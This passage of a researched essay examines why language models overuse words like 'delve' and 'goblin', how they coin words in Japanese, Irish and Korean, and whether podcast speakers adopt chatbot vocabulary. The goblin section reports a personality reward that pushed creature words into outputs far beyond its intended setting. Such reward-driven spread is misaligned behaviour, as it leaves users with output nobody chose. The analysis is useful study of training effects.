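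The participants slightly preferred the abstracts without the words, but the difference was small enough to be chance (p = 0.174). In half of these pairs, one abstract had a form of "delve" in its first sentence, and participants chose the other abstract about 58% of the time (p = 0.023). In the remaining pairs, they slightly preferred the abstracts with the words, but this difference could easily be chance too. Juzek and Ward suspect that some participants already knew "delve" as a ChatGPT word, or noticed it during the study, and became wary of it.

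The abstracts were also a problem because Juzek and Ward had told ChatGPT which words to use, whether or not they suited the paper. One abstract, about spinal injuries, contained the awkward claim that "these findings surpass previous knowledge". A reader might mark it down for the awkwardness without having any opinion of the word "surpass".

Juzek and Ward's 2025 experiment avoided forcing words into the text. Llama Instruct wrote 500 versions of each of 50 abstracts, and the researchers looked for versions that happened to differ in vocabulary. They gave each word $w$ a score based on its rate in the Instruct text, $f_I$, and in the Base text, $f_B$:

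$$\text{score}(w) = \frac{1}{1000} \times \frac{f_I(w) - f_B(w)}{f_B(w)} \times 100.$$

A word's score is its percentage increase divided by 1,000. "Revolutionize", which rose by 1,160%, scores 1.16, while "of", which rose by 2%, scores 0.002. An abstract's score is the sum of its words' scores. Juzek and Ward removed all versions containing any of the original 21 words, so that the words' notoriety would not distort the result again. They then chose 30 pairs of versions that were similar in length but differed greatly in score. The high-scoring abstracts averaged 7.2 and the low-scoring ones 1.7.

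Researchers recruited 400 people in English-speaking parts of the Global South, because AI companies often hire raters there. About 90% of them were from Africa. Nearly half failed attention checks, read too fast or stopped early, which left 4,039 ratings. Raters chose the high-scoring abstract 52.4% of the time.

Juzek and Ward report this as highly significant (p < 0.01), but that test treats every rating as independent, although each participant rated up to 20 pairs and there were only 30 pairs in all. They also fitted a model that allows for differences between participants and between pairs, but the significance they report from it is for a difference from zero, when the relevant difference is from 50%. Their figures imply a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points, so 52.4% is only about 1.5 standard errors above an even split, a gap that could easily be chance. The result fits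 the hypothesis but doesn't confirm it.

The word "nuanced" also pulled the result down. It adds 8.3 points to an abstract by itself, more than the average total for the high-scoring abstracts. High-scoring versions that contained "nuanced" won only 46.6% of their pairs, compared with 54.5% for those that didn't. Participants may have recognised "nuanced" as they had "delve", but Juzek and Ward noticed the pattern only after collecting the data.

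### How a slight preference could become a strong habit

A preference of 52.4% seems far too small to make a word dozens of times as common, but preference training can amplify it. In the usual method, the model that stands in for the raters gives each answer a score $r$, and the gap between two scores matches the odds that a rater picks one over the other. If raters choose answer A over answer B 52.4% of the time, the gap is

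$$r_A - r_B = \ln\frac{0.524}{0.476} \approx 0.096.$$

Training then makes high-scoring answers more probable, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. If $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty, and training runs until no further improvement is possible, the odds of A against B change to

$$\frac{P_{\text{new}}(A)}{P_{\text{new}}(B)} = \frac{P_{\text{old}}(A)}{P_{\text{old}}(B)} \times e^{(r_A - r_B)/\beta}.$$

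*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI's paper on a forerunner of ChatGPT, gives $\beta$ as 0.02, which makes the multiplier $e^{4.8}$, or about 120. Real training stops well short of this optimum, and OpenAI added another term that kept the model closer to ordinary text. But the calculation shows that a model can end up overusing a word even if raters like it only slightly or don't notice it.

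### Do the words come from the raters' dialect?

A popular explanation for models' overuse of "delve" is that the word is ordinary formal English in the countries where companies hire raters. The idea spread in April 2024, after the programmer and essayist Paul Graham wrote on X that "delve" in an email was a sign of ChatGPT. The Nigerian news site TheCable reported that many Nigerians objected. Willison's *How cheap, outsourced labour in Africa is shaping AI English* summarises the journalist Alex Hern's suggestion that AI companies often outsource rating work to countries like Nigeria, where formal English has a slightly different vocabulary, so raters there may have rewarded answers that sounded right to them.

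Public information about OpenAI's early raters doesn't fit this explanation well. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* describes the raters for ChatGPT's forerunner as contractors from the freelance site Upwork and the data company Scale AI. Among the 19 who answered a survey, 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American. One was Zimbabwean, and none was Nigerian or Kenyan. The survey was small and voluntary, and ChatGPT's own raters may have been different people.

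OpenAI also selected these contractors partly for how well their rankings agreed with those of its researchers. That would have weakened any preference the researchers did not share. But the contractors wrote thousands of sample answers for the model to imitate, so their wording could influence the model more directly than through their ratings.

Juzek and Ward looked for the 21 words in the International Corpus of English, a set of matched text collections from different countries, and found no national variety in which they were especially common. This is a weak test for rare words because most of the collections have only about a million words. If "delve" were as frequent there as in older PubMed abstracts, it would appear about once in each of them.

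*Stylistic Transfer from Annotator Communities to Large Language Models* (Chooi, 2026) is the most direct test. In March 2024, Scale AI cut off workers in Nigeria from Remotasks, its platform for rating and labelling work. Meta released Llama 2 in July 2023 and Llama 3.1 in July 2024. If Meta used Scale AI's workers, as Chooi thinks very likely, Nigerians could have rated answers for Llama 2 but probably not for Llama 3.1.

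Chooi had the base and chat versions of Llama 2 and Llama 3.1 answer the same prompts, then compared how often each pair of neighbouring words occurred in their answers and in collections of Nigerian and American English. The comparison uses the Jensen-Shannon distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with nothing in common. Both base models were closer to Nigerian English than to American English, by 0.0149. After the training that produced the chat versions, this gap grew to 0.0182 for Llama 2 and shrank to 0.0133 for Llama 3.1.

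Llama 2's distance from Nigerian English grew slightly, from 0.6913 to 0.6946, but its distance from American English grew more. Chooi describes this as Llama 2 moving towards Nigerian English. The changes are tiny, and Chooi gives no margin of error. The Nigerian and American collections also contain different kinds of text, and Meta changed other parts of its training between the two models.

The best support for Chooi's reading comes from contractions. The chat version of Llama 2 wrote "it is" and "is not", and formal Nigerian English also tends to avoid contractions, but Llama 3.1 moved towards "it's". If all chatbot training made models more formal, Llama 3.1 should have moved away from contractions too.

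For "delve", the results point the other way, if anything. The word was about four times as common in the Nigerian collection as in the American one, but that ratio is based on only 5 occurrences in one and 22 in the other. After the later training, it became eight times as common in Llama 2 and six times as common in Llama 3.1, which probably had no Nigerian raters. Llama 3.1 ended up using it more often than Llama 2, and both chat models used it more often than the Nigerian writers did. Chooi draws no conclusion about "delve" because the numbers are so small, with only 7 and 12 occurrences in the chat models' answers.

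*AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages* found that words for emphasis, importance and care are among the most overused in several languages. A dialect of English can't directly explain the overuse in other languages, although a model's overuse of such words in English might carry over into them.

Raters might also favour the words for reasons unrelated to dialect. Juzek and Ward suggest that people who have to judge unfamiliar text quickly may treat impressive vocabulary as a sign of quality. Young raters may also have preferred words that were becoming more common. About three quarters of the contractors in OpenAI's survey were under 35, and use of nearly all of the 21 words was already growing before ChatGPT. The 2025 experiment can't separate these explanations because it had no comparison group of older people or of people from countries such as the United States.

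### The goblins

Outsiders have to infer what happened in training, but OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a case in which the company could examine its own rewards and training data. After OpenAI launched GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly familiar in conversation, and the company began checking for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen a few "goblins" and "gremlins" asked for the check to include those words. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and "gremlin" by 52%. The words appeared mostly in metaphors, and OpenAI did not find the increases alarming at the time.

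The increase was larger with GPT-5.4, and this time OpenAI found where it was concentrated. ChatGPT let users choose a personality, and one option, "Nerdy", instructed the model to be an "unapologetically nerdy, playful and wise" mentor. Nerdy produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin". It used the word about 78 times as often per response as the rest of ChatGPT.

The instructions could explain some playfulness, but not why the word "goblin" kept becoming more common from one model to the next. OpenAI therefore looked at reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model produces answers and receives a reward for each. It compared answers to the same task with and without the creature words. In 76.2% of the datasets it examined, the reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality tended to be higher for answers with "goblin" or "gremlin".

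OpenAI gave this reward only when the Nerdy instructions were present. Even so, as the creature words became more common under those instructions during training, they rose by nearly the same proportion without them. The company describes a loop with five steps:

1. Training rewards a playful style.
2. Some of the rewarded answers contain a distinctive word.
3. The model uses that word more often in the answers it produces during training.
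4. Some of these answers become examples for supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate sample answers.
5. The model becomes still more likely to use the word.

This loop runs entirely inside OpenAI, unlike one in which models learn from public text that earlier models helped write. The company found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin" in the fine-tuning data for its next model, GPT-5.5. It also found that "raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon" had become tics, but that most uses of "frog" were appropriate.

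OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and goblins became less common in GPT-5.4's responses. OpenAI also removed the reward that favoured creature words and filtered those words out of training data. GPT-5.5 had already begun training by then, and it used the creature words more than GPT-5.4 did, even though it never had a Nerdy option. For Codex, its coding agent, OpenAI resorted to a written instruction not to mention goblins. Gizmodo's *‘Never Talk About Goblins’* reported the instruction, which was in code that OpenAI had published and also covered raccoons and pigeons.

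The case is good evidence that a reward can spread a word well beyond the setting the reward was meant for. It is weaker evidence for each step of the loop. OpenAI did not report training a second model without the Nerdy reward, so it can't say how much of the increase came from the reward and how much from the reused answers. It also published percentage increases without the underlying rates, so readers can't tell how often the models mentioned goblins to begin with.

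Overused words may have different causes. OpenAI designed the reward that promoted "goblin" for one playful personality, but ChatGPT was overusing "delve" in scientific abstracts years before that personality existed. Juzek and Ward suspect that a slight bias among raters led preference training to promote "delve", but they had no access to the scores that ChatGPT's answers received in training. OpenAI could compare those scores as it did for "goblin".

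## Do language models coin words, and how are those words built?

Language models produce words that no dictionary contains, in addition to overusing existing ones such as "delve" and "goblin". Researchers have described at least four ways this happens. A model can combine pieces of characters that don't belong together, add a familiar ending to a familiar stem, make up a translation when it lacks the right word, or arrive at a name for something while exchanging messages with other models. The results range from gibberish to names that Korean speakers had already coined.

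### Characters made from the wrong pieces

When a tokenizer splits "lower" into "low" and "er", both parts are still recognisable. Chinese, Japanese and Korean text can break into pieces smaller than a single character. Computers usually store text in UTF-8, which represents each character as one or more bytes, and most characters in these languages take three. Unicode, the standard behind UTF-8, includes more than 100,000 Chinese characters (called kanji in Japanese) and 11,172 Korean syllable blocks. A model's vocabulary has room for only a small share of them. GPT-3.5 had single tokens for 549 kanji and 129 Korean blocks, and had to write each of the others as two or three tokens, predicted one at a time.

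Iwamoto and Kanayama (2024), in *LLM Neologism*, showed how these steps can go wrong. One of their examples is the non-existent Japanese word 勤勠, which mixes 勤務 ("work") with 勤怠 ("work attendance"). The two real words share their first character. In UTF-8, the second characters are:

| Character | Bytes | Where it occurs |
|---|---|---|
| 務 | E5 8B 99 | 勤務, "work" |
| 怠 | E6 80 A0 | 勤怠, "work attendance" |
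| 勠 | E5 8B A0 | the false word |

The false word's second character, 勠, is a rare character that has the first two bytes of 務 and the last byte of 怠. Because the two real words appear in similar contexts, a model that has written the first two bytes of 務 may still give some probability to the last byte of 怠. If the program picks that byte, the result is 勠, which makes no word here.

Iwamoto and Kanayama proposed that such errors arise from two common two-character words that share a first character and occur in similar contexts. They identified two such words for every false word they found on the web, and the false character was always the second character.

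They also tried to produce the errors deliberately. They listed likely mixtures of common words, then collected 3,187 responses from models asked to describe Wikipedia topics whose titles contained the source words. They report one false word in these responses, from Elyza, a Japanese version of Llama 2 with only 701 kanji in its vocabulary. They found examples from GPT and Llama 2 by searching the web, but none from three Japanese models with between 2,835 and 7,235 kanji.

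The models made so few errors that comparing them provides only weak evidence, but the explanation makes sense because a model that writes 務 as a single token can't get the character's last byte wrong. Iwamoto and Kanayama therefore recommend larger vocabularies for these languages, though a multilingual model can't easily fit every character into its vocabulary.

These strings hardly count as words, because they have no meaning or pronunciation of their own. Iwamoto and Kanayama had to guess at the meaning of one Japanese sentence when they translated it for their paper. They wrote that something needed to be "clearly" explained to tourists, and marked the guess with a question mark.

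### Familiar endings on familiar stems

The chatbot in Rips's post used "actorive" several times, including in the phrase "direct actorive eventuality recovery". The repetition is easier to explain than the first use, because once the word was in the conversation, the model was predicting its next words from text that included it.

Rips found no trace of "actorive" in the Oxford English Dictionary or through Google. Google's AI answer nevertheless presented this new word as an old one, "an archaic or reconstructed variant" found in early phonetic research or badly transcribed Latin. A commenter found the same string of letters in a Latin quotation on Wiktionary. Another explained that it was "actori", a form of "actor" meaning "to the actor", with the ending "-ve", meaning "or". The Latin is unrelated to the chatbot's adjective or to phonetics.

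Rips also asked the chatbot about the word. It answered that "actorive" was not really an established term and suggested "agentive" or "agent-centered" instead. When he asked whether it had coined the word, it answered "In a sense, yes" and said it had followed the pattern of "agentive", "causative", "stative" and "performative" because the discussion needed a short label for a distinction that kept coming up.

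This explanation is plausible, but it isn't evidence of how the word arose. A model produces accounts of its own behaviour in the same way as any other text, so it would probably have given Rips a similar answer whether or not it was true. A commenter, Jonathan Smith, made this objection. Rips agreed that he should have raised it himself, but he still thought that some of the factors in the explanation had played a part. Another commenter recalled asking ChatGPT for new words and receiving a false etymology of "smile" in support of one.

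A better test would use the model's probabilities instead of the chatbot's opinion. Someone with access to those probabilities could replace "actor" with other nouns and see how often "-ive" became a likely continuation. They could also remove "agentive" from the earlier conversation, if it was there, and check whether "actorive" became less likely. Rips reports no such test.

Gokul Madhavan, also commenting on the post, felt that "-ive" belongs on stems with a strong verbal sense and that the natural adjective from "actor" would be "actorial". Of the four words the chatbot listed as its pattern, only "agentive" adds "-ive" to a noun for someone who acts. If the chatbot formed "actorive" by analogy, the word may come more from "agentive" than from a general rule of English.

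Controlled tests show that models can apply word-building rules to invented words. In a "wug test", named after a made-up animal in a classic study of children, the participant sees an invented word and must supply another form of it, such as the plural. *Community size rather than grammatical complexity better predicts Large Language Model accuracy* (2025) found that models and people did about equally well overall. Some people turned the invented "fomputer" into "computer", a kind of mistake the models did not make. The models did worse in Catalan than in the other languages tested.

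A wug test supplies the new stem, so it measures only part of what coining requires. Models sometimes invent the whole word. *LLMs Got Rhythm?* (2026), which used a program to check whether Greek verses written by models rhymed, suggests that capable models do this when the standard vocabulary can't satisfy the rhyme. Claude 4.5 produced "pyrafí", which a Greek reader could understand as "fire-coloured", apparently by analogy with "chrysafí" ("gold-coloured"). Other inventions, such as "tsínglo", sounded Greek but had no recoverable meaning.

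Models differ in how they build words when the task leaves them more freedom. *How do Language Models Generate Slang* (2025) compared slang coined by models with slang coined by people. GPT-4o tended to coin words whose meanings followed closely from their parts, while people were more playful. A Llama model built much simpler words than either. "Actorive" fits the pattern for GPT-4o, since its meaning is easy to guess, but one word isn't enough to establish what chatbots generally do.

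### Words invented in translation

Irish is a low-resource language, meaning that models have little digital text in it to learn from. In *Synthetic Fluency*, Castilho, Fitzsimmons and colleagues (2025) had two versions of ChatGPT translate three English texts into Irish: a news article about wind turbines, another about computer processors, and a talk about synthetic life. The models were GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o mini, both now several generations old.

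Counting only nouns and verbs, Castilho and colleagues found 73 invented words, 21 from GPT-4o and 52 from the smaller model. They give the rates as 0.86 and 2.14 per 1,000 tokens, which probably understates the problem. The texts had 225 sentences and, by the paper's count, 24,194 tokens. That is about 108 tokens per sentence, a plausible number of characters but not of words. GPT-4o invented a word about once every 11 sentences, and the smaller model about once every four.

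Some of the inventions are grammatically impressive. When translating "When we first sequenced this genome" into Irish, GPT-4o rendered "we sequenced" as "shraitheamar". English uses "sequence" as both a noun and a verb, and GPT-4o used the Irish noun "sraith", meaning "series" or "sequence", as a verb too. Changing the initial "s" to "sh" marks the past tense, and the ending "-eamar" means "we", so the form would be correct if Irish had such a verb.

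"Tendeann", GPT-4o's translation of "tends", is built the other way round, from the unchanged English verb "tend" and "-eann", a regular Irish present-tense ending for stems whose last vowel is "e" or "i". According to Castilho and colleagues, Irish has no single verb that means "tends to". The researchers noticed that many of the invented words resembled learners' mistakes, and an English speaker learning Irish might make this one.

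Most of the invented words were nouns. The smaller model translated "windmill" as "gaothmhoill", from "gaoth" ("wind") and "moill", which looks like "mill" but means "delay". The model also turned "blades" into "blaide", although Irish already has the word "lanna".

About half of the 73 words followed the rules of Irish spelling and grammar (71% of GPT-4o's and 40% of the smaller model's). The smaller model translated "you know" as "aknowimid", which breaks these rules because it contains a "k", a letter the traditional Irish alphabet lacks, and has an ending that means "we".

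The models usually invented Irish technical words because they had not learned the standard ones, not because Irish lacked them. Castilho and colleagues put only three of the 73 words in a category for good attempts at terms with no official Irish translation. One was "seanríochtaí", literally "old kingdoms", for Archaea, a group of single-celled organisms. For many of the other 70 words, the researchers could give the standard Irish word.

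The experiment's design also made invented words more likely. In a pilot, general news texts produced none, so the researchers chose technical texts that were more likely to cause problems. They told the models to translate everything except names, and if a model left a word in English, they pointed it out and asked again. A human translator under the same rule might also invent words. The rates are therefore little evidence of how often the same models would have invented words in everyday Irish.

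A more recent test found invented words in much simpler sentences. In *Grammar Engineering Meets LLMs*, Lam and Uí Dhonnchadha (2026) had OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b translate 50 short sentences from Cantonese into Irish. Half of them mention a tractor, because the collection started from a tractor manual. The Irish for "tractor" is "tarracóir", but the model's most common translation was "tráchtóir", a well-formed word that does not exist. Its ending, "-óir", works like "-er" in "driver". The model also produced "tróchar", "trachtar", "traicéad" and "tráctor".

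Judges with expertise in the languages rated 18–22% of the Irish translations as fluent, depending on whether the instructions were in English or Cantonese. When Lam and Uí Dhonnchadha disregarded the invented words, the figure rose to 36–40%. About nine of the 50 sentences therefore missed a fluent rating only because they contained invented words.

In the opposite direction, the model translated "tarracóir" correctly in only six of 25 Irish sentences. In the others it translated the word as "robber", "rabbit" or "printer", among other things, often choosing a meaning that suited the rest of the sentence. The model evidently had not learned the real Irish word well, which helps to explain why it produced "tráchtóir" instead.

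These results suggest that models invent words outside specialised vocabulary too. But they don't show that newer models are worse, because translating from Cantonese is an unusual task and gpt-oss-120b was never one of the strongest models. Neither study tested the leading chatbots of late 2026. Lam and Uí Dhonnchadha note that other researchers have reported the same behaviour in Faroese, another language with few speakers, where invented forms could make up a noticeable share of online text.

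### Building a word from given parts

A translator has to match an existing word, so Kim and colleagues studied coining more directly by giving models the parts of 839 recent Korean words and asking for a new word made from each set. They left out words that join their parts unchanged, so the model had to choose which pieces to keep and how to order them. The main scores count only words that the model had been unable to define, which limits the effect of memory.

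In 63.1% of cases, GPT-5.6 sol produced exactly the word that Korean speakers use, compared with 15.5% for GPT-3.5 Turbo. The 13 commercial models averaged 37.4%. Telling them what the word should mean raised the average only to 37.9%, and adding a sentence with a gap for the word raised it to 40.1%.

Even when a model didn't produce the same word as people, it could build its own by the same method. For example, it might form a blend, as people had, but cut the words in different places. On the words that Kim and colleagues used in a further experiment with groups, models working alone from the parts used the same method as people in 82% of cases.

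In this task, someone has already chosen the parts of the word, which is much of the creative work. When Kim and colleagues gave models only a description of the concept, the commercial models used the same method as people just 43.1% of the time. Nearly half of the words that models coined this way were blends.

### Four agents in a group chat

The group experiment is closer to how slang arises. Kim and colleagues took 25 real Korean words whose origins they could trace and reconstructed the community in which each appeared. In one case, the participants had to share which Buddhist-style goods sold well at a fair and how young customers reacted.

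Each simulated community had four agents, all running on the same model. Every agent received a personality, some background on how the community talks, and a description of the thing that the real word names, without the word itself. Over twelve episodes, the agents sent one or two short chat messages per turn. They were never told to coin a word, but they were told that no fixed word for the thing existed yet. Afterwards, each agent separately reported whether a word had arisen and what it was. A word counted as shared if at least two of the four agents reported it.

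| Model | Sessions with a shared name | Sessions matching the human word |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 20% | 0% |
| GPT-5 | 86.4% | 22.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 95.8% | 29.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 44.4% |
| GPT-5.6 sol | 100% | 47.4% |

The last column includes near matches. GPT-5.6 sol's 47.4% is nine of 19 sessions, and in five of those nine the agents' name matched the human word exactly. The number of sessions varies because Kim and colleagues again excluded words that the model could define. There were few sessions and each was run only once, so small differences between models mean little, but the difference between GPT-3.5 Turbo and the 2025 and 2026 models is far too large to be chance.

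In 97.2% of the commercial models' sessions with a shared name, at least two agents had used the name in the chat before the final interview. Several of the newest models usually arrived at the final name in the first episode.

Four copies of one model might agree easily because a name that is probable for one is probable for the others, so Kim and colleagues also ran groups in which every agent used a different model: Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6 sol, Solar Pro 4 or Gemini 3 Flash. These mixed groups formed a shared name in 97% of sessions and matched the human word in 53%, which shows that different models can also agree. GPT-5.6 sol and Gemini 3 Flash proposed 25 of the 31 shared names.

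The instructions had a much larger effect. They included a reminder that Korean speakers often turn long expressions into new words by joining words, adding prefixes or suffixes, blending fragments or keeping only the first syllables. On three models, Kim and colleagues tested what happened without this help:

| Instructions | Sessions with a shared name |
|---|---|
| No personalities, community background or reminder | 8–24% |
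| Personalities and community background | 38–84% |
| Personalities, community background and reminder | 88–94% |

The 100% for GPT-5.6 sol therefore applies to agents in a lively setting that were given a fairly strong hint to coin words. Without a hint, agents seldom coin anything. GPT-3.5 Turbo received the same hint and still formed no shared names, so the hint can't account for the whole result. Newer models respond to it differently from older ones.

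The reminder also affected the kind of word the agents made. When it mentioned only ways of shortening, 44% of the names were abbreviations, compared with 32% under the neutral wording and 18% of the corresponding human words. The agents' frequent use of abbreviations may partly reflect a real pressure to shorten what people say often, as Kim and colleagues suggest. But single models given only the concept, with neither a conversation nor this reminder, formed abbreviations just 7.2% of the time.

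Matches with human words also call for some caution, because a model may have seen a word in training even if it can't define it. Familiarity clearly helps when a model builds words from parts. GPT-5.6 sol reproduced 80.5% of the words it could define and 63.1% of those it couldn't. Similar partial memory could explain some of the matches in the group chats.

### Agreeing on a name without inventing one

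Other researchers have used the naming game, which predates language models, to study how model agents settle on a shared name. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2025) describes the standard version. Agents start with no words, meet in pairs and try to name an object. If the listener knows the speaker's word, both keep that word and drop any others. If not, the listener adds it to the words it knows. After many of these exchanges, the whole population can settle on one name without anyone organising it.

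Versions of the game for language models usually supply the names in advance. In an experiment by Ashery and colleagues, which *In Search of Machine Normativity* (2026) discusses, 24 agents met in random pairs and each picked a name from a pool of ten, with a reward if they matched and a penalty if they didn't. The population settled on one name, which could differ between runs, but the group favoured some names even when individual agents showed no such preference. In *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus* (2026), the ten options were single letters. In such games the group chooses among existing names, whereas Kim and colleagues' agents had to come up with one first.

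*In Search of Machine Normativity* also describes a follow-up naming-game study by Flint and colleagues, in which groups of different sizes chose between pairs of competing words. Larger populations of agents favored one word more strongly, and above a certain size, every population that reached agreement chose the same word. That size ranged from two agents to about ten thousand, depending on the model and the words.

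If coined names behave the same way, large groups of agents running on one model could arrive at the same new word without any contact. That would remove one obstacle to the spread of a word like "actorive", which came up in a single conversation. But the researchers chose all the words used in these games, so this has not been tested.

Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, question whether the games show conventions emerging. The naming game is well known in research, so a model may have learned from its training text how the game works and how it usually ends. Agents repeating a result they learned in training would look the same as agents that reached a convention through their own exchanges. The objection is weaker for the Korean group chats, which don't follow the rules of a well-known game, and it doesn't apply to the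 simpler point that the agents produced new names.

### Whether people have adopted the words

The nearest thing to evidence that people adopt words coined by models comes from the false Japanese words. Iwamoto and Kanayama cite a blog post reporting that gibberish words from ChatGPT had later appeared on a number of websites. But when they searched for such words themselves, many of the pages they found appeared to be machine-written. Some had "AI" in the title, and others included a statement that they used AI to summarise videos. A false word on a machine-written page is still model output, even if a person published the page.

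Rips wrote about "actorive" because he doubted that it was a word, and the commenters only discussed the word. Castilho and colleagues ask whether Irish speakers who often come across invented forms might begin to use them, but they did not study readers. Kim and colleagues studied communities that contained no people, and they describe the outcome as a shared name at the end of a short interaction, not an established convention.

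None of these studies followed a model's coinage into later human use. Until one does, "actorive", "shraitheamar" and "tráchtóir" remain nonce words. Some of the names from the Korean group chats are established neologisms, but only because people had coined the same words first.

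## Do people take up a model's words in their own speech?

Two studies of podcasts suggest that the words chatbots overuse became more common in speech, at least for a while and in talk about science and technology. The change is much smaller than in scientific papers, and for "delve" it didn't last. An experiment also shows that a short session with a chatbot can change which of two familiar words a person uses. All of this research is about existing words; researchers haven't tracked whether people adopt words that chatbots coin.

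Some people say they have noticed the effect in themselves. Hiromu Yakura, a researcher at the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, realised about a year after ChatGPT came out that he was using "delve" more, according to Scientific American's *ChatGPT Is Changing the Words We Use in Conversation*. Tech Times UK's *Tech Investor Says AI Is Affecting How She Talks* (2026) reports similar impressions from professionals who hear chatbot phrases in their meetings. Such impressions are weak evidence, because people also notice a word more once they associate it with chatbots.

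Written text can't show whether people have taken up a model's words, because readers can't tell which words came from a chatbot. Anderson, Galpin and Juzek (2025) call this problem "human-authorship indeterminacy" in *Model Misalignment and Language Change*. People in a live conversation have no time to consult a chatbot, so their words come from their own memory. But a lecturer may read out a script that ChatGPT wrote. Language Log's *AI Spontaneities?* (2026) points out how much spontaneous conversation differs from fluent reading and rehearsed presentations. Researchers therefore look for podcasts in which people talk without a script.

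### Finding unscripted conversation

*Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication* (Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues, 2024) is the largest study of this kind. It has grown since the first version and now covers 737,083 hours of conversation from 824,634 podcast episodes.

Yakura and colleagues began with 1.4 million English-language episodes published between January 2017 and April 2026. A program checked the middle ten minutes of each episode and kept those with at least two speakers and four changes of turn. This removed monologues but could leave scripted conversations, so three people listened to clips from 399 episodes and rated how spontaneous they sounded, judging only by hesitations, filler words, repetitions and slips. The researchers trained a classifier on these ratings and used it to score the rest. It was right about 90% of the time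 on episodes kept aside for testing.

They also transcribed every episode with the same speech recognition model. In YouTube's own transcripts, "um" had suddenly become more common around May 2020, probably because YouTube had changed its software. For the words of most interest, a language model then checked the meaning of each occurrence, so that the count for "swift" would not include Taylor Swift or the SWIFT banking network.

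### Choosing the words to follow

To find the words that ChatGPT prefers, Yakura and colleagues gave human texts to several GPT models and asked for a polished, improved or clearer version. They then compared the originals with the edited copies. If $p_{\text{human}}$ is the share of originals that contain a word and $p_{\text{GPT}}$ is the share of edited copies that contain it, the word's score is the logarithm of an odds ratio:

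$$\text{score} = \ln\frac{p_{\text{GPT}}}{1-p_{\text{GPT}}} - \ln\frac{p_{\text{human}}}{1-p_{\text{human}}}.$$

For example, a word found in 1% of originals and 10% of edited copies has an odds ratio of 11 and a score of 2.4. A word that the models neither add nor remove scores zero. The final scores combine results from three kinds of scientific abstract and three models available before GPT-4o.

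"Delve" had the highest score. When GPT-3.5 edited arXiv abstracts, the odds that an abstract contained the word rose about 380-fold. "Underscore", "comprehend", "bolster" and "boast" also scored very high.

### A control made from other words

Yakura and colleagues used a synthetic control to separate ChatGPT's effect on the use of "delve" from changes that would have happened anyway. Economists have used this method to study policies such as California's tobacco control programme, comparing California with a weighted mix of other states because no single state resembles it closely enough. For "delve", the mix consists of words that ChatGPT should not have affected.

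Let $y_{j,t}$ be the frequency of control word $j$ in month $t$. The estimate of how often people would have said "delve" without ChatGPT is

$$\hat{y}_t = \sum_j \omega_j\, y_{j,t}, \qquad \omega_j \ge 0, \qquad \sum_j \omega_j = 1.$$

A program chooses the weights $\omega_j$ so that the mix matches the frequency of "delve" as closely as possible over the six years before ChatGPT's release. The weights then stay fixed, and any later gap between "delve" and the mix is the estimated effect of ChatGPT. Frequency means the share of episodes that contain the word at least once, so one speaker who uses the word often can't raise it much.

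The control for "delve" in science and technology podcasts is 24% "arc", 20% "dose", 16% "convey", 12% "trauma" and 11% "Mars", with small weights on six other words. It deliberately contains no synonyms. If people began to say "delve" instead of "explore", "explore" would become rarer, and a control that included it would exaggerate the effect. The current version of the paper excludes the 20 words closest in meaning to the word under study, along with any word that ChatGPT clearly favours or avoids. Scientific American, reporting on an earlier version, described the controls as synonyms such as "examine" and "explore".

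Yakura and colleagues repeated the procedure for 100 control words, treating each as if ChatGPT had affected it, to see how large a gap chance could produce. None departed from its own control as sharply as "delve" did, which gives a p-value of 1/101, or about 0.01.

### The rise and fall of "delve"

The main measurement covers December 2023 to May 2024, months 13 to 18 after ChatGPT's release. In that period, the share of science and technology podcast episodes containing "delve" was about 44% above its control. The table also gives the gap for the last six months of data, November 2025 to April 2026, with 95% intervals in brackets.

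| Podcasts | Months 13–18 | Last six months |
|---|---|---|
| Science and technology | +44% (+22 to +63) | −15% (−35 to +8) |
| Education | +32% (−5 to +75) | −11% (−40 to +31) |
| Business | +31% (0 to +67) | −30% (−50 to +3) |
| Sample of all categories | +9% (−15 to +32) | −35% (−57 to −7) |
| Sports | −7% (−40 to +41) | −38% (−68 to +13) |

The rise is clear only in science and technology. It is likely but uncertain in education and business, and there is no good evidence of it in sports or in the broad sample. This order fits the idea that people who read the most chatbot-influenced text changed first, but the intervals are so wide that the real differences between categories could be small.

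A rise of 44% is much smaller than the 1,360% rise that Kousha and Thelwall found for "delve" in research papers. People write more formally than they talk, so the two figures needn't match, but the difference suggests that most of the extra "delves" in papers came from chatbots' drafts and edits. Anderson and colleagues reach the same conclusion.

The gap peaked in mid-2024 and then closed. By the last six months, "delve" was below its control in all five groups, although the interval excludes zero only for the broad sample. That sample had shown no clear rise, so its later fall isn't simply a return to normal. The control may have become less accurate, since by April 2026 it was extrapolated from data more than three years old.

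The turn came when OpenAI made GPT-4o free to use. On the same arXiv abstracts, GPT-4o raised the odds of "delve" about 40-fold, compared with 380-fold for GPT-3.5, and GPT-5 lowered them. People were therefore seeing the word less often in chatbot output. At the same time, many were learning to recognise it as a chatbot's word, which gave some of them a reason to avoid it. The podcast data can't separate the effects of these two changes.

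### The other favoured words

Yakura and colleagues built a control for each of 3,535 words in science and technology podcasts, counting forms such as "delve" and "delving" together. They then fitted a line to the gap between each word and its control, letting the slope change at the release date $T$:

$$\Delta_t = \alpha + \beta_{\text{pre}}\, t + \beta_{\text{post}} \max(t-T,\, 0) + \varepsilon_t.$$

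The gap $\Delta_t$ is a difference of base-10 logarithms, and $t$ is in years. If $\beta_{\text{post}}$ is positive, people's use of the word began to grow faster than their use of its control after ChatGPT came out.

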